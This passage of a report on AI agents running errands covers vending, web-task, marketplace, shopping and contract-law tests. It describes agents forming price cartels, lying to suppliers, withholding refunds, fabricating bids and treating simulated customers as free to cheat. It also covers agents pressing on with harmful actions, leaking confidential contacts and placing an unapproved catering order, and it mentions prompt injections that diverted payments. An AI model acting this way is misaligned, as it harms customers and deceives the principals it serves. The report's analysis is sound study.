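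The agents assumed that an order had arrived once its expected delivery date came. That was the model's error, but a more helpful scaffold could have limited the damage. If the failed restocking had returned "order still in transit" instead of an error, the agent would have had the right explanation. In a real errand, a principal can tell the agent to mark an order as received only after someone at the address has confirmed it.

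Agents rarely recovered, but Gemini 2.0 Flash did in one run. After giving up and producing nothing useful for hundreds of messages, it noticed that the supplier had sent the delivery e-mail after the model's failed attempt to fill the machine. It tried again, found the goods there, and made some sales.

### Whether a full context window was to blame

An agent that runs for months fills its context window many times over, but Backlund and Petersson found only a weak relation between the day a model's 30,000-token window filled up and the day it stopped selling. Across nine models the correlation was 0.167, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. If full windows had caused the collapses, models whose windows filled early should have stopped selling early too. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its window filled, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days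 before.

GPT-4o mini also did worse with 60,000 tokens of history than with 30,000 or 10,000. Without a daily fee, it sold no more than before and tended to get stuck waiting for the next day.

A correlation across only nine averages can't rule out some role for memory. Once the window is full, the scaffold drops old text at every step, so the agent might lose an important fact weeks later. But the results are evidence against the simple account in which an agent works well until its window fills and then fails. The cause also seems to differ from that of the deletions in Summer Yue's mailbox, where the agent lost an instruction to compaction. A vending agent that thought its order had arrived probably still had the confirmation in its window and drew the wrong conclusion from it, which better summaries wouldn't have prevented.

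### A longer year with worse suppliers

The models in the original test are now old, and Andon Labs has replaced the test. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes the new version on its *Vending-Bench 2* page. The agent runs the business for a simulated year. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries come late or fail, and customers ask for refunds. The score is the money balance at the end, averaged over five runs, so unsold stock no longer counts.

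A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the agent sees up to 69,000 tokens at a time, has tools for notes and reminders, and pays for the text it generates. The system prompt emphasizes profit and includes a warning that payments are irreversible.

Scores rose quickly in 2026. Inc. reported an average of about $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with $5,478 for Gemini 3 Pro. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached $11,181.87, according to TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator. That record is less than a fifth of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy would earn, though apparently no person has played through the year.

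In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents each run a machine at the same location. They can e-mail one another, trade and send money, and they often end up in price wars. The agents know that their rivals are AIs but not which model runs which machine, because the models go by human pseudonyms. In a round on 24 July, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with about $3,200. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) attributes the $11,182 to competitive play, but TechFeed lists it as the solo result, an explanation that fits the Arena balances better.

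### Price cartels and unpaid refunds

Agents in early 2025 mostly failed because they got confused. Stronger models stay on course for longer, but some cheat. Andon Labs, as quoted by Inc., reported that Opus 4.6 had colluded on prices, deceived other players, exploited a desperate one, and lied to suppliers about exclusivity and to customers about refunds. It once offered a customer a $3.50 refund and then reconsidered. Futurism also reports that it formed a price cartel in the Arena.

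The refund shows how the score can reward dishonesty, since every dollar the agent withholds stays in its final balance. The prompt also encourages the agent to seek profit. The same model might behave differently with broader instructions, such as to treat customers fairly and obey the law.

More profitable models were not consistently more or less honest. When Andon Labs tested Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both received hundreds of refund requests for faulty goods. Opus 4.7 paid none of them and invented rival quotes when negotiating with suppliers. GPT-5.5 refunded everyone, cited real prices and still earned more than Opus 4.7 in the Arena, though it joined price cartels. The next Claude model, Opus 4.8, earned less and behaved better. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it still joined cartels, but less often than its predecessors.

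Claude Fable 5 then behaved worse and performed poorly. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted less. It also planned to make a rival dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the rival's prices. In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed price-fixing. GPT-5.5 rejected every such offer, and Fable 5 finished behind both models. When run on its own, Fable 5 earned less than Opus 4.7.

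In other simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in nine of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in four of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many e-mails to other agents, which gave it more chances to propose a deal. The share of its e-mails that tried to coordinate was also more than double that of Opus 4.8, so the number of e-mails doesn't fully explain the gap.

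The reasoning that Fable 5 wrote before it acted is more worrying than the counts. In one run it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". It also reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were only simulated. An agent in a real shop can't be certain that the shop is real, so a model that treats "this is only a test" as permission may mistake a real shop for a test and act on that permission, even if it would pay customers it knew were real.

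TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids on the way to its $11,182 result, and TechFeed reports that it colluded with rival agents in the Arena. Five days earlier, Anthropic had said that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. The reports and Anthropic's claim could both be true, since a model may rarely deceive across many kinds of test but still do so when its only goal is to increase a bank balance.

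A principal therefore learns little about an agent's honesty from its profits. Checking honesty requires reading the agent's correspondence and comparing the refunds customers were due with the refunds they received. Average profit is also a poor measure of reliability unless the worst run is reported with it. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces another vending simulation, points out that final outcomes alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. It lists newer simulations of online shops and a supermarket, some of which trace gains and losses to particular actions or score each part of the business separately.

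### From a simulated office to live websites

TheAgentCompany (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates office work. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an imitation software company on private servers, with 175 tasks and partial credit for each checkpoint an agent reaches. Partial credit helps researchers see progress, but it suits errands badly. An agent that chooses a menu and agrees a price but never sends the order would pass two of three checkpoints, even though no food arrives.

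ClawBench gives agents 153 tasks, including purchases, reservations and job applications, on 144 live websites. A person first completed each task and identified the web request that would place the order or send the form. When an agent tries to send that request, a browser extension saves and blocks it, so no restaurant receives a false booking. A language model then compares the agent's run with the person's and marks it pass or fail.

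The best of eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 51 tasks, or 33.3 per cent. Qwen 3.5 completed 26.1 per cent and GPT-5.4 completed 6.5 per cent. All eight models failed the same 68 tasks. Sonnet 4.6 cost an average of $7.51 per attempt, or about $22.50 per completed task. GLM-5 completed fewer tasks, 24.2 per cent, but cost about $2.65 per completed task.

Many runs failed because the agent reached the final confirmation page and didn't press the button, which happened often with six of the eight models. Some of this may be appropriate caution, since pausing at "Place order" for approval fails this test but would be correct in many real arrangements. Other agents gave up early. GPT-5.4 ended 85 of its 153 runs itself, after an average of 13 actions per task. Sonnet 4.6 tended to persist too long, with a median of 120 actions in failed runs and 64 in successful ones. In many of the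 long failures, the agent repeatedly tried to get past a site's defences against bots.

Those defences make the score hard to interpret. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that a failed task on a live site may reflect the site's restrictions as well as the agent's own limits. *FP-Agent* (2026) tested browsing agents on specially built pages without such obstacles. The agents had to book a flight, shop and use a forum, and every agent completed every task, typically within three minutes. Those tasks were also simpler than ClawBench's, so the difference in scores doesn't measure the effect of bot defences alone. ClawBench's lower score is still the more useful one for someone who wants an agent to book a restaurant table.

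ClawBench may be too easy in some respects. It left out sites that demand an identity document or a code sent to a phone, and purchases that couldn't be safely blocked. But all eight models ran in the same OpenClaw scaffold with a 30-minute limit, which GLM-5 hit 69 times, so a different scaffold might produce higher scores. The models date from early 2026 or before.

The more recent *EverydayBench* (November 2026) tests agents on 77 everyday digital tasks on the live web, using success conditions that people wrote before any agent ran. The best of 23 combinations of model and settings passed 42 tasks (54.55 per cent). The tasks differ from ClawBench's, so the higher pass rate doesn't measure how much agents improved between the two benchmarks.

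The high-scoring agents in EverydayBench lost points most often for making claims that the page they cited didn't fully support. For example, an agent might report that a caterer delivers on Sundays when the caterer's page lists only Sunday opening hours. The AI Village's agents made a more serious error of this kind when they turned a charity's refusal into an endorsement. The cheaper agents in EverydayBench more often left out a required file, put it in the wrong format or failed to look into what the user needed.

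### Requests that an agent should question

All these tests use tasks that make sense, but in *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 90 tasks that don't. The researchers, from Microsoft, NVIDIA and the University of California, Riverside, used agents that control a desktop computer through its mouse and keyboard.

In 30 of the tasks, a harmless request becomes harmful in context. For example, a user asks the agent to share agenda notes with colleagues, but the file also contains private notes. Another 30 leave out important information. In one, the agent is told to run "a script" to tidy a folder that contains two scripts, one of which deletes everything. The remaining 30 are contradictory or impossible, such as a request to protect confidential files by giving every user full access to them.

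Across nine models, the agents decided to press on in 80.8 per cent of cases and carried out the unwanted action in 41.3 per cent. Claude Opus 4 pressed on least often, at 63.3 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 most often, at 95.5 per cent. Llama-3.2-11B tried to press on in 88.8 per cent of cases but completed the action in only 17.7 per cent, mostly because it lacked the skill to finish, so a more capable model that pressed on as often would do more harm.

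The researchers refined the tasks in trial runs until they reliably provoked the behaviour, so these percentages don't describe ordinary use. Danelski (2026) writes in *Blind Ambition*, the university's press release, that the agents "caused damage" 41 per cent of the time, but the study's figure covers any unwanted action that an agent completed inside a virtual machine. The models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

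The tasks with missing details are the most like errands. Agents made up e-mail addresses and transfer amounts instead of taking a few seconds to ask the user, just as o3 made up its venue budget in the AI Village. They kept going in 74 per cent of these tasks and completed the unwanted action in 42.6 per cent.

Warnings in the prompt reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. When the prompt told agents to pause before each step and consider the context, the share of cases in which they continued anyway fell from 63.3 to 21.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4 and from 84.4 to 44.4 per cent for GPT-4.1. Some agents noticed the problem and went ahead regardless. o4-mini wrote that the requested file permissions were insecure, recommended safer ones, and then typed the insecure command. Claude Sonnet 4 noted that a 54-gigabyte disk couldn't hold a 20,000-gigabyte section, but continued because the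 user had asked for it. A supervisor therefore can't assume that an agent will avoid a risk it mentions in its reasoning.

### How small error rates add up

An agent can be good at every step and still fail most of its errands. Suppose an errand has 20 steps, the agent gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, and the errand succeeds only if every step does. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is 0.95 to the power of 20, or 36 per cent. At 99 per cent per step, it is 82 per cent. To reach 90 per cent overall, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.5 per cent of the time.

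Checking an agent's work can make it more reliable without a better model. Suppose each attempt at a step has a 95 per cent chance of success, and a check after each step catches nine in ten failures and allows one retry. Of 1,000 first attempts, 50 fail. The check catches 45 of these, and the retry fixes about 43. Each step is then 99.3 per cent reliable, and the whole errand succeeds 86 per cent of the time.

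| Steps in the errand | 95 per cent per step | 99 per cent per step | 95 per cent, with a check and one retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77 per cent | 95 per cent | 96 per cent |
| 10 | 60 per cent | 90 per cent | 93 per cent |
| 20 | 36 per cent | 82 per cent | 86 per cent |
| 40 | 13 per cent | 67 per cent | 75 per cent |

The steps in a real errand aren't independent, and in Vending-Bench the failures came in clusters. One false belief about a delivery spoiled nearly everything after it, while other runs went well for months. Clustering can actually raise the share of perfect errands. If an agent fails at every step in one errand out of 20 and makes no mistakes in the other 19, its average per step is still 95 per cent, but 95 per cent of its errands succeed, compared with 36 per cent if failures were independent. Such an agent is more dangerous to trust, because a principal who has watched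 ten perfect errands has no warning that the next will fail completely.

Dependence is a bigger problem for checks. The calculation assumes that the check has its own source of information, which the manager agent in the newsroom trial lacked. If a check catches only half of the failures, the 20-step errand succeeds 59 per cent of the time.

The retry may also fail for the same reason as the first attempt. A website that blocked the agent a minute ago will probably block it again, as seems to happen in the long loops in ClawBench. If a retry works only half the time, the check that catches nine in ten failures raises the overall success rate to 57 per cent. A retry can also do harm on an errand, for example when an agent wrongly concludes that a cake order has failed and orders a second cake.

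METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, expresses reliability over longer tasks as a time horizon. This is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model's 80 per cent horizon is therefore shorter than its 50 per cent horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the 50 per cent horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that lost money in Anthropic's shop, and at 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

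If a model were equally likely to go wrong in every minute of work, its 80 per cent horizon would be about a third of its 50 per cent horizon. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of 320 minutes would then have an 80 per cent horizon of 103 minutes, and a principal who wanted 95 per cent reliability could hand over only about 24 minutes of work. Few people would accept an agent that fails to arrange a dinner half the time, so the shorter horizons are the relevant ones for errands. They are also growing, and the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80 per cent horizon.

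METR's tasks are mostly software, though, where an agent can run its code and see whether it works. METR also measures tasks by a person's working time. Arranging a dinner may take an organiser only four hours of work, spread over three weeks of waiting for replies. Being able to program for four hours doesn't show that a model will remember to follow up with a caterer on the ninth day.

### What a simulation can't supply

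The people on the other side of a deal are the hardest part to simulate. In the original Vending-Bench, every wholesaler with a real address answers, and customers can't ask for anything. A model could therefore do well in it and still be prone to agreeing to discounts, the weakness that cost Claude most in the office shop. Andon Labs used some of its experience with real machines in the second version, adding refund demands and dishonest suppliers. That version still covers only tricks its designers thought of, and nobody had anticipated the forged board minutes that a reporter tried.

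Simulations also shorten delays. A simulated year passes in hours or days, and the agent can skip to the next morning whenever it has nothing to do. A real agent has to wait, and it can fail if its scaffold doesn't wake it, its notes no longer make sense or its model is no longer available. ClawBench doesn't cover this stage. It blocks the order at the last moment, so it can check whether an agent entered the right address but not whether lunch was delivered.

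These tests include few legal constraints. Agents running simulated vending machines can form a cartel without harming anyone or being investigated, but the same e-mails between real shops could be evidence in a prosecution. Outside simulation, the Stockholm café needed food permits, and the agents in Anthropic's shop nearly broke a little-known law about onions. A simulation can include such rules only if its designers know about them, so an agent can score well without having to check whether it is allowed to do something.

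Finally, simulated helpers don't improvise. When the goods weren't in storage, the second agent in Vending-Bench reported an error, while a human stocker would probably have said the delivery was late and come back later. The most common cause of collapse in the simulation might therefore have been harmless in a real shop with a sensible helper. But people also improvise in ways that hurt agents, as Anthropic's staff did when they asked for discounts, so a simulated score can be either too low or too high.

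## Experiments in which agents bargain and buy for people

In December 2025, Claude agents bought and sold the real belongings of 69 Anthropic employees, who couldn't step in until trading ended. Anthropic ran the same market four times with different mixes of models, so it could compare what a stronger and a weaker agent got for the same person with the same things to sell. The office shops and users' reports don't allow that comparison.

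### A market among colleagues

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold things for volunteers from the company's San Francisco office. Each volunteer had a budget of $100, which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, adding what the person's agent had earned and subtracting what it had spent. Before the trading, Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers shaped that agent's system prompt. One participant, Rowan, asked for and received an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck.

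The agents traded on Slack. The scaffold went through them in random order, and on its turn, each agent could post an item, make an offer or close a deal. No agent asked its owner before agreeing to anything. Anthropic says it doesn't think people should use agents this way in the real world.

The four runs happened at the same time. In runs A and D, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In runs B and C, each participant's agent had a 50% chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Only the deals in run A counted, but participants didn't learn this until they had answered a survey about the results of all four runs.

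In run A, the agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listings. Of the participants Anthropic asked, 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service. But the participants were colleagues who had volunteered and were spending the company's money, and one told his agent that he didn't want to seem like a haggler. The customers who pressed Claude for discounts in the office shop bargained much harder.

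### What the weaker model cost

In an ordinary market, people who pay for a better agent may also own better things, so their higher prices prove little about the agent. In runs B and C, participants were assigned models at random. Those with Opus completed about two more deals on average than those with Haiku. Their items were also seven percentage points more likely to sell, but that difference could be due to chance.

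Opus also got better prices, averaging $3.64 more than Haiku on the 44 items that each model sold in one of the two mixed runs. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 with Opus and $35 with Haiku. Among the published sales with the same buyer and seller in both runs, the largest price gap was for Celine's broken folding bike, which Rowan bought for $65 from an Opus agent and $38 from a Haiku agent.

Anthropic then analysed all 782 deals from the four runs to separate the effect of the seller's model from that of the buyer's. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. If the models were equally good, gaps this large would occur by chance about 3 per cent of the time for sellers and 1.5 per cent for buyers. Each gap is roughly an eighth of the average price of $20, so a person who made five trades through Haiku would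 end up about $13 worse off than with Opus.

When both sides use Opus, the two effects almost cancel, and the price is 23 cents higher than between two Haiku agents. The price advantage therefore depends on having a better agent than the other side and would mostly disappear if everyone upgraded.

Anthropic also reports that an Opus seller got $24.18 on average from a Haiku buyer but $18.63 from an Opus buyer. That $5.55 gap compares different items, so the $2.45 is a better estimate of what a Haiku buyer lost. It may still be too high, because the agents chose which deals to pursue and Opus may have found better opportunities.

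*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a simulation of bargaining between suppliers and their customers, supports the same conclusion. The most capable models came within 1.11 percentage points of the greatest joint gain a deal could produce. As buyers, they also took advantage of sellers who were in a hurry.

The owners' instructions made less difference than the model did. Sellers who wanted their agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic accounted for this, aggressive sellers had no clear advantage, and aggressive buyers didn't pay less either. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of models because people chose their own bargaining style.

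### Losses that the owner doesn't notice

Of the 28 survey participants who had used Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the results of their Opus run higher and 11 ranked those of their Haiku run higher. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage.

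With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant by the usual test, so a moderate preference could have gone undetected. But the disadvantage wasn't obvious, even to people who had seen the results of all four runs.

A seller in an ordinary market would see only one result. If Celine's agent had sold her broken bike there for $38, she would have had no reason to complain, and a case report would have counted the sale as a success. The other run shows that a different agent could have got her $27 more from the same buyer.

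People can also undervalue an agent that serves them well. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), participants negotiated with help from AI, and letting an agent negotiate for them produced the largest gains. Only 19 per cent preferred this, while 44 per cent preferred an AI that advised them. The researchers hadn't told participants how well the AI performed, so many may have been unsure whether to trust it.

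### From a wish to 19 ping-pong balls

In one of the smallest and best-documented trades in Project Deal, an employee called Mikaela told Claude to buy something as a gift for itself, and her agent bought 19 ping-pong balls from a colleague called Shy. The table lists the steps of the trade and marks where the result could differ from what an owner wanted.

| Step | What happened | How the wish could get lost |
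|---|---|---|
| Interview | Mikaela allowed one purchase under $5 as a gift for Claude | The owner leaves out something important and Claude doesn't ask |
| Instructions | Her answers shaped her agent's system prompt | The prompt omits or changes a detail |
| Search | Her agent found Shy's listing | The agent overlooks a better item, or another agent buys it first |
| Bargaining | Her agent offered $3 | The agent pays too much or relies on a false description |
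| Agreement | Shy's agent accepted, and neither agent consulted its owner | The owner can't stop a purchase they don't want |
| Handover | Shy brought the balls to the office, where Anthropic keeps them for Claude | The seller doesn't turn up, or the item is not as described |

Mikaela's wish was very hard to get wrong, because almost anything under $5 would have satisfied it. Another participant came to collect his purchases and found that his agent had bought him exactly the same snowboard he already owned. His interview had probably covered what he liked but not what he had at home. The agent followed his tastes but bought something he had no use for. Asking him one question before the deal would have prevented this.

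Owners can easily spot unwanted goods at the handover, but they can't see the lower price another agent might have negotiated. In satisfaction surveys, they will therefore tend to report unwanted goods more often than bad bargains.

Agents can also invent details while bargaining. One employee offered a free day with her dog, and an interested colleague's agent replied late, saying it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects Claude was playing the part of a human online. The outing went ahead, but an invented home could matter if the owner wanted to know where her dog would spend the day.

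### A simulated market with a known best deal

Project Deal shows that one agent got a better price than another, but not whether either found the best deal available. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) could calculate this in *Magentic Marketplace* because they designed the whole market. The larger version of the market has 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors, with an agent for each. The customers' agents search for businesses, exchange messages, receive offers and pay.

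The researchers measure each purchase by the customer's gain, which is the value of having the request met minus the price paid. They set that value at twice the average price of the items. For example, if a customer wants a dish that costs $11 on average, at a restaurant with outdoor seating, meeting the request is worth $22. The customer gains $12 if the agent pays $10 at a suitable restaurant, but loses $9 if it pays $9 at one without outdoor seating. If the agent pays $13 when a suitable restaurant charges $10, the customer gains $9 instead of $12.

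This measure covers only losses from poor choices. If the sellers' agents colluded to fix prices, as some did in Vending-Bench Arena, the best available deal would get worse too, and the buyer's agent would still seem to have chosen well.

When agents received the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the maximum total gain. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and most models did worse again when they got more search results. With 100 results instead of three, the total gain in the restaurant market fell by 4.3 per cent for GPT-4o, 44 per cent for GPT-5 and 65.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result may understate what it can do.

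Most agents contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but didn't get better results. Bansal and colleagues suggest that conversations with unsuitable businesses fill the context window and lead to poor early offers, which the agents then accept.

All the models favoured the first offer they received, choosing it in 60 to 100 per cent of cases, and they rarely chose the third. The preference was weakest for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where it took the first offer 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent. A business could therefore gain more from answering quickly than from lowering its price.

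In a related test of search rankings, the three businesses were identical. If their offers were identical too, the customer lost nothing when the agent took the first one, and the test doesn't prove that an agent would ignore a better offer later. Customers can still guard against that risk by requiring several quotes before any payment, as Aaron Stuyvenberg did when his assistant bought a car.

The researchers also let businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions, such as invented awards, warnings about food poisoning elsewhere, and prompt injections (text written to look like instructions to the model). Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4o and two small open models were vulnerable, and prompt injections often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business.

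No one seems to have published a replication of these experiments with 2026 models, so current agents may wait longer before accepting an offer. But newer evidence suggests they can still be manipulated. In the shopping tasks of *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), popularity claims such as "Sold 50k+ units" lowered every tested model's accuracy by 18.5 to 24.5 points. The Magentic businesses made such claims in capital letters with exclamation marks, which models may dismiss more easily than a plain, plausible sales figure.

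### Picking from a list

Shopping experiments examine only the agent's choice, without any bargaining. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 models book New York hotel rooms from two or three listings at a time, drawn from 179 real hotels. Each model saw every set of listings twice, the second time in a different order. If a model picked the first listing both times, the order decided the booking.

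Five small open models, which few people would trust to make purchases, chose the first listing 88 to 100 per cent of the time. The other 23 models' choices depended on the hotels' features, but their preferences differed widely. On the same tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini at $393.

Kireyev estimates how much weight each model gives to price and to guest reviews, then converts the ratio into dollars. At a rate of about $250 a night, GPT-5.4 chose as if an extra point on a ten-point review scale were worth $107. For GPT-5.4 Nano, a smaller model, the figure was $500. Studies of human travellers suggest between nothing and about $61, though they measured this in different ways and nobody gave people the same tasks as the models. The models' figures also depend on the prompt. Asking Phi-4 Mini to reason before answering cut its figure from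 $1,020 to $147.

Some travellers would gladly pay more for a better hotel, so the more expensive room isn't necessarily a loss. But the prompt didn't specify the traveller's preferences, so the model spent the money according to its own. A traveller who cares about the difference has to tell the agent how much a better room is worth to them, because a maximum price alone leaves the agent free to spend up to it.

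Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, tested how position and labels together affect agents' choices in a mock shop with eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the products and randomly added labels. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all avoided products marked "Sponsored", favoured those marked "Overall Pick" and preferred the top row. With eight identical products, the published estimates imply that GPT-4.1 would choose the top-left product 37 per cent of the time and the bottom-right one 4 per cent. Without a position effect, it would choose each product 12.5 per cent of the time. Telling the agent to ignore position made no significant difference.

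Human shoppers may be at least as influenced by the order of options as agents are. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports a song-choice experiment in which people favoured early positions more than most models did.

The effect of a seller's claims can also be measured in money. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, showed models two matched products, added one sentence of praise or framing to one of them, and raised its price until the model chose it only half the time. At equal prices, six kinds of sentence each won at least 95 per cent of choices, but the extra price the model would accept ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 per cent. On $100 headphones, the strongest sentence would be worth $21.40 to the seller. Paying some of this premium may be reasonable if the product really is a best-seller, but the model had no way to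 check. The fullest tests used GPT-4o, an old model, so newer ones may accept smaller premiums.

### After the agreement

Most of these experiments end before the riskiest part of an errand. A Magentic purchase ends with payment, and the hotel and shopping tests end with a choice, so none of them cover late deliveries or refunds. In Project Deal, people exchanged real goods, but they were coworkers who met at a party to do it. Anthropic doesn't report whether all 186 exchanges took place, or what happened if someone changed their mind.

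*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulates more of this stage, including shipping, meetings and cancellations, in a second-hand market with 100 agents. After 30 simulated days, the researchers copied the market several times and ran each copy for another week, with one of five models controlling the same 20 traders. In some copies these traders kept only their ordinary instructions, in others they also got sales targets with deadlines, and in the rest they also got orders to cheat. The market records a deal as complete once both sides confirm it, whatever the buyer has received.

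With ordinary instructions, the tested sellers agreed 916 deals. In 141 of these (15.4 per cent), both sides confirmed that the deal was complete even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than advertised. When the sellers were told to cheat, the share rose to 33.4 per cent. All five models also tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer without being told to. They made 71 such attempts under ordinary instructions and 107 when they had deadlines.

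Agents can easily promise the same item to more than one buyer, because the market doesn't reserve an item when its seller accepts an offer. Each agreement can look sensible on its own, and the agent notices the conflict only if it checks its earlier promises. Automatically taking an item off sale after the first agreement would prevent most of these conflicts without a better model.

Agents also confirmed purchases too early. In the market where all 100 agents used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 321 confirmations came before the scheduled delivery or before a meeting at which the buyer could inspect the goods. An owner who checks only whether the purchase is complete would believe that the goods had arrived. The simulation doesn't cover buyers who receive the wrong item and want a refund.

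## Unapproved orders, spending limits and who has to pay

A bad purchase in Anthropic's market experiment cost a volunteer a few dollars of the company's money. In Manchester, an agent helping to organise a public meetup reportedly placed a catering order for £1,426 (about $1,900) without approval. A caterer is an outside business that expects to be paid, and contract law determines who owes it the money. Most spending controls sold for agents would have stopped the order only if the agent had paid by card.

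### The Manchester meetup

The meetup took place on 1 April 2026, from 5 to 9 pm, at the Motel One hotel by Manchester's Royal Exchange. According to the event's website, OpenClaw Manchester (2026), entry was free and five people were to give talks or demonstrations. An agent called Gaskell would open the evening and later answer guests' questions live. The hotel was one of the sponsors.

The website presents the meetup as "organised and co-ordinated entirely by Gaskell". Semafor, whose reporter got an e-mail from Gaskell promoting the event, describes a team of seven agents overseen by three people. Gaskell ran on OpenClaw and used Anthropic's models. Khubair Nazir, a 19-year-old student at Manchester Metropolitan University, was behind the project and said he was still experimenting.

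Gaskell had offered the reporter an "exclusive". When the reporter asked about it, they learned that Gaskell had offered the same exclusive to other journalists. Gaskell refused to list those journalists because its media lists were confidential, but when the reporter asked for the raw logs of its actions, it handed over the names and some of the correspondence. An agent tested by Shapira and colleagues had leaked a social security number in much the same way. Nazir said the agents can't tell a public conversation from a private one.

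Gaskell also said that another of the agents had placed the catering order and lost its e-mail access as a result. This is the only source for the order, so it deserves some caution. Real logs are better evidence than an agent's summary, but a language model can write a convincing log of something that never happened, just as o3 reported hashes for files that didn't exist. Semafor doesn't quote the caterer or say whether the food arrived or who paid.

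The agent's punishment was losing its mailbox, which suggests that it ordered by e-mail. If so, it may not have needed a way to pay.

### How an e-mail commits money

*The impact of agentic AI on English contract law* (Holder and McDonald, 2026) explains that a contract requires an offer, an acceptance, consideration (something of value from each side) and an intention to create a legal relationship. A payment card isn't required. Suppose a caterer quotes £1,426 for a certain menu and date. If the agent replies "Could you do it for less?", nobody owes anything. If it replies "Yes, please go ahead", the two sides probably have a contract, and the caterer can send an invoice after the event.

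English courts ask what a reasonable person would have understood from the messages, so the agent doesn't need intentions of its own to form a contract. A caterer who reads "please go ahead" will understand that they have an order. Holder and McDonald think this test can cover offers and acceptances written by AI if the system stays within limits set by people who intend to make contracts. They are less sure about deals that no person has read or approved.

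Withholding a card therefore stops the agent from paying, but it can still run up a debt. Cancelling may also cost money. If the caterer charges half the price for cancellations within 48 hours of the event, an organiser who discovers the order the day before and cancels it owes £713.

Taking away the agent's e-mail access prevents further orders but doesn't cancel this one. It may make matters worse, because the caterer's questions about delivery will go to a mailbox that no agent is reading. Someone has to write to the caterer and either confirm or dispute the order.

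### Whether the principal is bound

An AI system can't be a party to a contract, because the law doesn't recognise it as a person. If the caterer has a contract, it is with whoever deployed the agent. Lawyers have suggested two ways to reach that result.

One legal approach is to treat the software as a tool. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate Jake Moffatt, a passenger whom the airline's chatbot had misinformed about claiming a bereavement fare. The airline tried to distance itself from the chatbot, but the tribunal called it "an interactive component" of the airline's website, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce*. If a court took the same view of an ordering agent, its orders would count as the operator's own. A private rule requiring someone to approve orders first would then make no difference to the seller. But Moffatt's case was about false information,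 not a purchase made by the chatbot.

The other way is to borrow the law on human agents, which depends on authority. Actual authority is what the principal has allowed the agent to do. The Manchester agent apparently had none for this order, because it acted without approval. Actual authority is harder to establish when the instruction is vague. Lewis Silkin's *The rise of AI agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that ordered a pizza in response to somebody's post and chose the type, seller, quantity and cost, none of which the post had specified. Someone who asks for a pizza has presumably authorised one at an ordinary price, but it's much less clear whether they have authorised four.

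Even without actual authority, an agent can bind its principal through apparent authority. According to Campbell's *Apparent authority*, the two basic requirements in English law are that the principal represented to the supplier that the agent had authority, and that the supplier relied on that representation. Apparent authority depends on how things looked to the supplier, who usually can't know the organiser's internal rules.

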